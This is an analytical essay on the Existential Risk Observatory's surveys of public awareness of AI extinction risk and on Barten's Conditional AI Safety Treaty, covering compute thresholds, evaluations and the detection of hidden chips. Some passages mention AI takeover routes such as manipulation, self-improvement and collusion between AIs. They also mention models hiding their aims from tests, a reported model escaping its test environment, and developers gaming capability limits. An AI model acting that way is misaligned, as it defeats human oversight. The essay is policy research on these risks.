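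A British survey suggests how much this could matter. Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities put almost the same question to 1,452 people in Great Britain in summer 2024. They also recruited through Prolific, but weighted the answers by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. They estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. PauseAI lists an Observatory result of 19% for the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, alongside the American 15% from April 2024. Elsey and Moss considered their 9% similar to the Observatory's results, but they were comparing it with the 7% and 11% from 2022. It is about half the later 19%. Differences in weighting, coding or wording may explain the gap, and any of these could also affect the American figures.

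Barten calls the method rough, says that some participants give contradictory or unserious answers, and does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. He puts more trust in the trend, which is reasonable as long as the bias stays constant. The bias may change if people who often take part in online studies hear about AI earlier than other people do.

When Barten posted the 24% result on LessWrong, a reader raised two other difficulties. Someone may know about the risk from AI but consider three other dangers more likely, and people who put AI in their top three may differ widely in how probable they think extinction is. Barten agreed with both points but doubted that either had much effect, since most people find extinction almost absurd and very few seriously worry about three other causes of it. He had also tried asking for probabilities, but many people gave a number, sometimes a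 high one, even if they did not see AI as an existential risk at all. The trends were usually similar for both questions.

The British data make the first difficulty look bigger than Barten allowed. About 90% of participants filled all three places on their lists. Climate change appeared in 58% of lists, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in 42%, pandemics in 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids in 25%. These answers may not reflect serious worries, but they fill places that AI could have taken. Voters for Reform, a right-wing party, tended to name AI most often, and Elsey and Moss suggested that this might be because they named climate change less, which left a place free. Similarly, if Americans have thought less about pandemics since 2022, AI could have moved into third place on some lists without anyone worrying about it more.

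Surveys that mention AI find more concern about it than surveys that ask people to name threats themselves. In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three threats from a list, and 17% chose AI or robots. A year later, Elsey and Moss estimated that 9% would name it unprompted. People may find the idea plausible only once someone suggests it, or they may be afraid of looking silly if they raise it themselves. In mid-2025 YouGov found that 43% of Americans were worried that AI could contribute to human extinction, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The numbers are lower when people have to choose one risk over others. In April 2023, the same month the Observatory got its 12% figure, a weighted Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 American adults found that few picked AI as the likeliest existential threat.

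These questions don't show whether people will vote on the issue. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 voters in May and June 2026 and found that 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. The second number matters more for Barten's purposes, because politicians can safely ignore a danger that voters believe in but rank below other issues. One of the magazine's analysts thought this could change quickly, as opinion on abortion did in 2022 after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

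One LessWrong reader thought that the Observatory had nearly reached its goal, with a quarter of Americans naming AI. Barten had written in the same post that "we're not there yet", because majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. In an EA Forum comment, he has also wondered whether AI would show a tipping point like the one that research on other subjects places between 10% and 25% awareness. The Observatory's figure has now passed that range. But naming AI on a form takes a few seconds, and a tipping point probably requires people willing to do more.

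### Tests of articles and videos

Alexia Georgiadis ran the Observatory's first experiment in December 2022, using ten surveys with 50 participants each. Participants answered the extinction question, read one article or watched one video, and then answered the question again. The items included a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, an explainer from Vox and three Dutch newspaper articles.

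The main result is the conversion rate, Barten's term for the share of participants who newly name AI, or rank it higher, after seeing the item. It ranged from 26% to 64% and averaged 40%. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised that estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did.

Barten has described the conversion rate as the share of people who changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. It also includes people who moved AI from third place to second, but they can account for only a small part of the 40% because so few people named AI beforehand.

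The Observatory repeated the test in April 2023 with seven American and British media items. This time it also asked people to rate how worried they were from 0 to 10.

| Item | Conversion rate | Rise in estimated probability (points) | Rise in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI from going rogue | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
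| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | between the Fox items and the rest | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |

Barten and Yampolskiy's op-ed tied for the smallest effect on readers' probability estimates, though it raised concern as much as Yudkowsky's piece did. Yudkowsky demanded in his headline that the world shut AI down, while Barten and Yampolskiy asked for more research. The comparison is shaky, with 50 readers per item, but it gives no sign that the Observatory writes more persuasively than the journalists and campaigners whose work it also tested.

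The Existential Risk Observatory attributed Fox's weak results to lower trust. More than 80% of participants had at least some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox surveys. Each conversion rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, but the gap is probably real, because the two Fox items combined fall well below the four best items combined. Trust is only one possible cause. The Fox video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, which is a much less direct warning than an interview with a professor who wants experiments to stop. Results also varied within one outlet, as CNN did far better in 2022 than in 2023. Geoffrey Miller, a reader of the first study, had credited CNN's success in 2022 to Hawking's reputation. Another reader, Jakub Kraus, pointed out that a CNBC article about Hawking had an unremarkable effect, and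 that most of the CNN video is an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, who speaks very well.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary one thing at a time, for instance by printing the same text under different mastheads. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace, 2024) came closer to this by testing arguments that weren't attached to any publication. Katja Grace and Nathan Young had written arguments for AI risk for the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group, and then asked members of the American public what they thought of them, in what Grace called a "casual little survey".

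A bigger weakness of the Observatory's design is the lack of a control group. Someone who lists pandemics and asteroids, watches a video about dangerous AI and then answers the same question again can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. Even an honest participant may name AI only because it is fresh in memory. A control group that read a neutral article about AI would be a better comparison than one that watched something unrelated, because unrelated material would not bring AI to mind. The Observatory acknowledged that it relied on self-reports and measured only short-term effects.

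The differences between items are some evidence against the idea that participants just wanted to please the researchers, since they should then have reacted to all the items about equally. The lowest conversion rate in the first study was 26%, so guessing the study's purpose and remembering what they had just seen could have added roughly 26 points at most to any item's rate. Subtracting this from the best item's rate leaves a real effect of at least 38 points, less a wide margin for chance. The effect may be smaller if a blunter video also makes the purpose easier to guess.

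Vasco Grilo, another EA Forum reader, objected to how the first study scored the probability estimates. The study counted any increase as an effect and any decrease as no effect, so it ignored the size of each change and the people whom an item had reassured. Otto replied that the full paper also reported average changes. These include the rise from 13.5% to 20.3%, which takes decreases into account.

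A LessWrong reader who was planning a similar project objected on more basic grounds, not wanting success to mean that more people had a new nightmare. Barten answered that people have a right to know and can handle their emotions. He said a talk had convinced him of the risk years earlier, and he had never regretted hearing it, although it sometimes caused him stress.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the closest outside study to the Observatory's debates, and similar doubts about method apply to it. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Nate Soares and Yudkowsky. The 89 people who completed both surveys gave a median estimate afterwards of 70% for the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development went on unimpeded. Of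 those new to the subject, 60% raised their estimate, but none of the self-described experts did. The audience had chosen to come, and Soares was promoting his own argument. The result for experts is still useful to the Observatory, which invites officials and journalists partly because they know little about the subject yet.

### Support for a pause

In April 2023 the Observatory also asked participants whether AI laboratories should stop training systems more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months, and whether the US government should impose a moratorium if they did not.

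| Question | Yes, before | Yes, after | Yes or maybe, before | Yes or maybe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories should pause | 24% | 39% | 61% | 73% |
| Government should impose a moratorium | 22% | 35% | 56% | 69% |

The post about these answers gives a sample size of 300, while the post about awareness gives 350 for the same study. Both describe seven items with 50 participants each, so 350 is almost certainly right.

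Support for a pause by the laboratories was highest among participants who watched the CNBC and CNN interviews, at 54%, and fell in one of the two Fox groups. In both the CNBC and CNN interviews, an expert argued for exactly this pause. The averages therefore do not show that learning about extinction is enough to make people want a pause, because some items also argued for one.

According to PauseAI, the Observatory found that American support for a government-mandated pause rose from 56% to 66%. The 56% matches the share who answered "yes" or "maybe" in 2023, before they were shown anything. Only 22% had said "yes", so anyone claiming that year that most Americans supported a moratorium would have been counting the third of the sample who answered "maybe" as supporters.

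### How long the effect lasts

In its funding appeals, the Existential Risk Observatory assumes that about half of the changes in opinion last. Its own tests did not measure this, because nobody surveyed the participants again. The claim first appears in its report on 2021, where it wrote that 15–20% of readers change their opinion after reading an op-ed and that about half of these changes last.

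Those numbers match the findings in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018), which describes two randomised experiments with five op-eds on policy. The NZ Herald reported that 50% of the control group agreed with the view in a given op-ed, compared with 65–70% of those who had just read it. About half of that gap had closed after ten days, and it had changed little more by day 30.

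The source is sound, and it has the control group that the Observatory's tests lack. But Coppock and colleagues measured agreement with a policy, while the Observatory measures whether AI comes to mind unprompted. People can keep an opinion long after they stop thinking about the subject, so someone could leave AI off their list within a week and still call it dangerous when asked. The Observatory could cheaply check whether this happens by asking the same participants the same question a month later.

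### The estimate of 1.8 million people

In an EA Forum comment, Barten estimated that the Observatory's media work had converted about 1.8 million people. He multiplied the audience of its articles by an average lasting conversion rate of 22%, about half the rate the tests measured directly after reading. These figures imply an audience of around 8.2 million.

That audience estimate is the weakest input. Barten based it mostly on circulation figures and said it might be too high. Many people who buy a newspaper or visit its website never open a particular op-ed. If only one in ten opened it, the total would fall to 180,000. The same person may also have read several of the articles.

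The conversion rate is also too high for ordinary readers. Prolific paid its members to read a whole article, but Barten assumed in the same calculation that a reader spends 57 seconds on a short piece and 123 seconds on a long one, which is not enough to finish most long op-eds. The borrowed claim about persistence is also uncertain, but it would have to be very wrong to matter as much as the other two.

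Barten also calculated that the Observatory's work produced 254 minutes of attention per dollar. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, had used a similar measure for video channels, multiplying viewing time by scores for the audience, the clarity of the message and how far they agreed with it. They found that good channels reached 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Barten's figure is not adjusted this way, so the two are only loosely comparable. The measure is also sensitive to its inputs. When the video maker Michaël Trazzi put his own figures for views and costs into their spreadsheet, his score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch defended the original cost figure because it included the time Trazzi had worked unpaid.

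Barten's numbers imply a total cost of $31,000 to $66,000, or about two to four cents per lasting conversion. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that Coppock and colleagues estimated that op-eds cost 50 cents to $3 per mind changed. If Barten's numbers were right, the Observatory would be more than ten times as cost-effective as their cheapest case, so an inflated readership figure is the more likely explanation.

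The rise in awareness from 7% to 24% corresponds to roughly 45 million American adults. Even if the figure of 1.8 million people is accurate and all of them were American, the Observatory could have caused only about 4% of the rise, and its share was probably smaller because many of its articles were in Dutch. ChatGPT, news about AI and larger campaigns must have caused nearly all the rest.

### Extinction or jobs

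The Observatory compared different ways of warning about extinction, but did not test whether warnings about other harms would have moved people more. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested this in a survey of 1,063 people. Extinction was the weakest theme in every group, while jobs and harm to children were the strongest. The paper assumes, much as Barten does, that elites and institutions decide an issue when the public does not care much about it, which in the United States gives the technology lobby the advantage. On this view, Barten is right to want public pressure, but his message about extinction is the least likely to produce it.

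Barten could answer with his distinction between regulation to prevent extinction and regulation to address job losses. Anger about jobs may lead to retraining schemes or taxes on automation, neither of which would stop a lab from training a dangerous model. Concern about children may lead to age limits for chatbots. Barten needs support for a halt to training, which probably requires some of the public to know why a halt would be necessary.

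One message may be able to cover both present harms and extinction. In July and August 2026, the American research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one story in support of safety rules worked with all four groups. It begins with present problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then describes an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ends with catastrophe. Barten and Yampolskiy's TIME op-ed went almost straight to catastrophe. The Observatory could test the longer version with its own question, to see whether people who hear about jobs first still name AI when asked about extinction.

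## How the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would work

Barten proposed the treaty in TIME on 15 November 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe AI training within their borders once humans came too close to losing control of AI. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would decide when that point had come. Barten chose them because they know how to evaluate models and, as public bodies, are independent of most AI developers. He argued that once the most powerful states had signed, each would have an interest in checking that the others complied and that nobody built uncontrollable AI elsewhere.

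The proposal builds on "if-then commitments", which are promises to take a certain measure if tests find a certain dangerous capability. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended them in *Science* earlier that year, and some AI companies already had their own versions, called responsible scaling policies. In *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), an episode of the London Futurists podcast, Barten described the treaty as combining these policies with older proposals for an international ban. He wanted governments to make the judgement because developers own shares in their companies and focus almost entirely on making models more capable.

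In July 2023 Barten and Meindertsma wanted to stop AI development at the level of GPT-4, but the treaty would not stop any training on the day states signed it. It would never affect narrow AI, such as a system for climate modelling. Barten told the podcast's hosts that even if he ruled the world, he would find it hard to impose a pause immediately, because AI was probably not dangerous enough yet and there were strong economic reasons to continue. But he wanted states to sign early, since another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might lead to AGI within a few months of training.

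He also expects the condition to make the treaty easier to sign. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, had compared worrying about existential risk to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. Someone who shares that view expects the halt never to come, so Barten sees no rational reason for them to refuse. This argument holds for the simple promise in the op-ed but is weaker for the full treaty, which would bring audits, reporting duties and inspections from the start. A sceptical government would have to accept these measures to guard against a risk it does not believe in, and trust the institutes not to raise a false alarm.

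### What states would agree to

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and expanded the promise into a set of provisions. These provisions would ideally apply to companies and governments, and to civilian and military models.

1. States regulate the development of any model that takes more than a set amount of computation to train. The institutes choose this compute threshold, revise it, and may add other criteria.
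2. Developers above the threshold submit their models to audits. Institutes or other public bodies run some of the tests with inside access, which lets them examine a model's workings as well as its answers. They test during development, at intervals the institutes approve. They may also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level.
3. Auditors, who could be accredited private firms, check whether a developer's information is secure, its risk procedures are sound and its staff take safety seriously.
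4. Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computation each one uses, so that nobody can quietly train a large model on rented machines.
5. States track sales and shipments of chips, look for data centres by satellite and power use, and allow inspections. Chips that report their own location or activity could help later, but need more research.
6. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the state makes the developer pause.

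The last step is the hardest politically, because a government would have to stop one of its own leading companies based on the judgment of a network that includes its rival. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research suggesting that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. The United States would then have to rely on a Chinese institute to assess Chinese models, including military ones, and vice versa.

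Several other drafts let a joint international laboratory keep working above the limit. Scholefield and colleagues allow no exemptions, which closes a loophole but also gives up a shared laboratory that might attract technical talent to the bodies that oversee the agreement.

The treaty also leaves out some harms that worry voters more than extinction does. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* lists mass unemployment and extreme inequality among the subjects for possible later work, perhaps in a broader convention.

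### Where to set the compute threshold

Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so the amount of computation is a useful first filter for risk. Computation is also easier to police than data or algorithms because, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), large training runs need physical equipment that inspectors can detect, count and restrict.

Scholefield and colleagues set no threshold. In the treaty drafts they reviewed, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager and colleagues, and by PauseAI, thresholds start between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the limits in four drafts from 2025, by Aaron Scher, Ananthi Al Ramiah and Miotti, each with colleagues, and by Anthony Aguirre. The third column below gives the number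 of H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, that would have to run for a month to reach each starting threshold, assuming each chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Proposal or law | Rules start at (FLOP) | H100s for a month | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 1 | Above 10²⁴, only an international consortium |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10 | Ban above 10²⁴ |
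| Bilge | 10²³ | 100 | Only a joint laboratory; ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | 10,000 | |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 10,000 | |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10,000 | Ban from the start |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10,000 | Ban above 10²⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10,000 | Ban above 10²⁷ |
| Biden's 2023 executive order | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | |
| SB 1047, vetoed | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | |

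Raising the threshold from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP would mean regulators had to deal with only a few companies and governments, rather than anyone who owned a single good chip. Miotti raised his starting threshold ten-thousandfold between his two drafts, so even people who want strict limits have not settled on a number.

### A loss-of-control risk of 0.002% a year

In the TIME op-ed, Barten suggested that developers could keep building general AI if they showed a regulator that a model's risk of loss of control was below, for example, 0.002% a year. Over 50 years, one system at that limit would have a 1 − (1 − 0.00002)⁵⁰ chance of causing loss of control, or about 0.1%. With twenty independent systems at the limit, the chance that at least one would do so over the same period is about 2%. If the systems shared the same flaws, they would tend to fail together, and the total risk would be between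 0.1% and 2%.

Barten put the risk that society accepts from nuclear reactors at 0.002%. But Scholefield and colleagues cite an American regulatory goal of keeping the chance of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, or 0.01%, which is five times as high. At that rate, the twenty systems would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one failure. Damage to a reactor core does not threaten humanity, so there is a good case for making the AI limit much stricter than either number.

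No current test could show that a model's yearly risk is below 0.002%. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, a regulator would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure. Running thousands of copies side by side would save time, but the copies would share the same flaws, and a model that hid its aims might behave well in every copy. Nuclear engineers avoid such a wait by calculating the risk from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has comparable figures for AI.

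Expert judgement is too coarse to fill the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2% with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

A developer might instead argue that its model is too weak to escape control. The British institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI have published a sketch of such a safety case for cyberattacks. This argument works best for obviously harmless models and becomes weakest near the danger level, where the treaty is meant to apply. If regulators enforced the 0.002% limit strictly, they would probably have to reject every leading general model, and the conditional treaty would become an immediate pause.

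Whether that happens depends on who bears the burden of proof. In the op-ed, Barten put it on developers. Scholefield and colleagues wrote that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but also that states should ensure a pause if the institutes determine that it does. Most likely, an institute will be unable to tell either way. It could then stop the model under the first rule or let it continue under the second, so the treaty would have to specify which rule applies.

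### Tests that cannot certify safety

Scholefield and colleagues concede that evaluations are an immature science. Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's score, and testers cannot foresee every way in which AI could cause harm. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, wrote in its *Summary* (2026) of verification research that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, but that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed AI down. This is a reason to stop earlier than Barten's treaty would.

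Scholefield and colleagues propose combining evidence from tests, security and governance audits, and safety cases. They also discuss Luca Righetti's proposal to work backwards from the evidence that would persuade a policymaker, for example a randomised trial of whether an AI could help non-experts make a biological weapon. This approach suits misuse better than loss of control, because nobody can safely run a trial of whether an AI would take over.

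Barten has since argued in a LessWrong comment that regulation depends mainly on awareness and political support, not on the quality of evaluations. He thought the money spent on evaluations should have gone to raising awareness and lobbying. He may be right about what it takes to get a treaty signed, but his own treaty would then depend on evaluations to work.

### Nobody has defined the trigger

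When Barten posted the op-ed on the EA Forum, a reader called its headline clickbait because it promised a solution, while the op-ed left the crucial details for the institutes to work out later. Barten changed the title there and explained that TIME had chosen the original. He said he had meant to outline a solution and that others would have to fill in a lot, including when to pause.

The Observatory has since begun working on that question itself. TakeOverBench, its website with PauseAI, starts from nine dangerous capabilities that researchers listed in 2023, such as cyberattack, long-term planning and the ability to spread copies of itself. It links capabilities to four ways AI might take over: with weapons of mass destruction, by manipulating people, by improving itself, or through collusion between AIs in powerful positions. The list on the site leaves out deception, although a deceptive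 model could make the other scores misleading.

Besides the unknown red lines, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory's *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* reports that nobody had run RepliBench, an important test, on new models for almost a year. The threat-model project, *Solving the Right Problem*, starts with a systematic review of published threat models, for which the team was still asking experts to suggest documents. The project later aims to get researchers to agree, and institutes could set red lines only after they do.

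These gaps also undermine Barten's claim in the 2024 op-ed that all AI at the time was "far below loss of control level" and would be unaffected. No disaster followed, but without a known danger level he could not have measured how far below it AI was. By May 2025 he said only that AI was "probably not at that level yet". Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2024 claim is weak evidence about the systems of December 2026.

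A LessWrong reader asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses the danger of waiting mathematically. In its model, a laboratory pauses for a fixed time while its computing power keeps growing. Its existing system carries some risk during every month of the pause, but afterwards the laboratory moves through the later stages of development faster, so it spends less time exposed to the dangers of each. In one worked example, the pause lowers total risk if it starts before month 12.8 and raises it if it starts later. The example does not settle the case against Barten's treaty, because his halt would last until someone had shown that training was safe, which gives alignment research time to make progress. But governments might give in to pressure and end the halt early, and the model would then describe their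 situation fairly well.

### Hidden chips and better algorithms

The podcast's hosts asked Barten how anyone could control AI when states have failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are harder to build. He called nuclear arms control a relative success because there had been no nuclear war in 70 years. One host put this down to luck and counted at least six near misses. Barten's stronger argument was that regulators could act on the supply chain for chips, which depends on a few companies, including a single German maker of the giant mirrors in chipmaking machines. He accepted that regulators probably could not stop one person with a computer, and he was sceptical of universal surveillance.

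Barten and Koopmanschap, a colleague at the Observatory, examined this answer in July 2026. They divided enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They consider the first two feasible with today's technology. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building, and states can halt chip production if they lose track of it.

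Finding hidden chips gets harder as sites get smaller:

- A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below.
- A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket.
- A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside.

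These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could run secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, but about a million would still be unaccounted for.

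The table of thresholds shows that ten thousand H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in a month, so satellites might miss sites that could break a much lower limit. A thousand H100s could do the same work in ten months. Violators could therefore use fewer chips for longer, which makes the limit on detection less clear-cut than a number of chips suggests.

Better algorithms make the threshold harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about seven months to two years. Scholefield and colleagues let the institutes lower the threshold, and cite suggestions for revising it yearly or every couple of months. Frequent revision keeps the rule up to date, but also brings it closer to covering sites that nobody can find.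 Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether restrictions on research could slow the decline in required computation. Such restrictions would be much more intrusive than anything in the 2025 provisions.

A reader of Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, pointed out that letting people keep using existing models, as Barten's treaty would, makes monitoring harder because busy chips would no longer be suspicious. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or specify what should happen when someone catches a violation. Both matter for getting a treaty signed. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a treaty's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify compliance.

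### Washington, Beijing and the rival drafts

In May 2025, after the United States and China had temporarily cut their tariffs, Barten called on Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in the South China Morning Post to sign a conditional treaty. He offered China controls on computing power that would apply equally to both countries, in place of the hardware restrictions that Washington had imposed alone. He also wanted China to join the international network of safety institutes. His TIME op-ed had listed China among the countries with an institute, but Scholefield and colleagues found that it had no official institute, only five organisations that together did similar work.

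Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both can still test models, but the changes show how much a treaty run by such bodies would depend on whichever government is in office. In 2024, Barten hoped that a Trump government might be "exactly what is needed". Two years later, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

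When the hosts asked whether a treaty was possible without a Chernobyl-style disaster first, Barten was unsure. He expected opinion to shift if AI gradually and visibly became more dangerous. He also saw the EU's rules, which already push companies towards responsible scaling policies, as a sign of what was possible. Scholefield and colleagues propose attracting reluctant states with trade and a share of AI's benefits. They cite research showing that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms, but their own provisions set no penalty for a state that refuses to pause.

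Barten said that people who work on existential risk strongly supported a treaty of this kind. The campaign groups PauseAI and StopAI, however, disagreed with waiting, and others preferred one central organisation to a network. He named no government that backed the treaty. In a later LessWrong comment, he wrote that the Observatory had "campaigned a bit" for a conditional treaty and would happily sign up for an unconditional pause, but that there was no appetite for either. If an immediate pause is at least as popular as the treaty, the treaty loses its main political advantage.

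*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, argues for conservative limits now instead of after a trigger, because nobody knows where the dangerous level is and more hardware spreads around the world with every year of delay. Once a model that can cause a catastrophe exists, states would also have to control how people use AI, which is more invasive than controlling training. This draft fits the evidence on detection better than Barten's does, but governments would have to give up much more before they have seen the danger.

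On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed another way to let development continue under conditions. The Next Web reported that they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. This agreement would be between companies, whereas Barten wants a treaty between states. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that developers could easily game it and that it misses much of what makes models capable. With a numerical limit, everyone could at least see when a developer had reached it, whereas Barten's treaty leaves that to the institutes' judgement.
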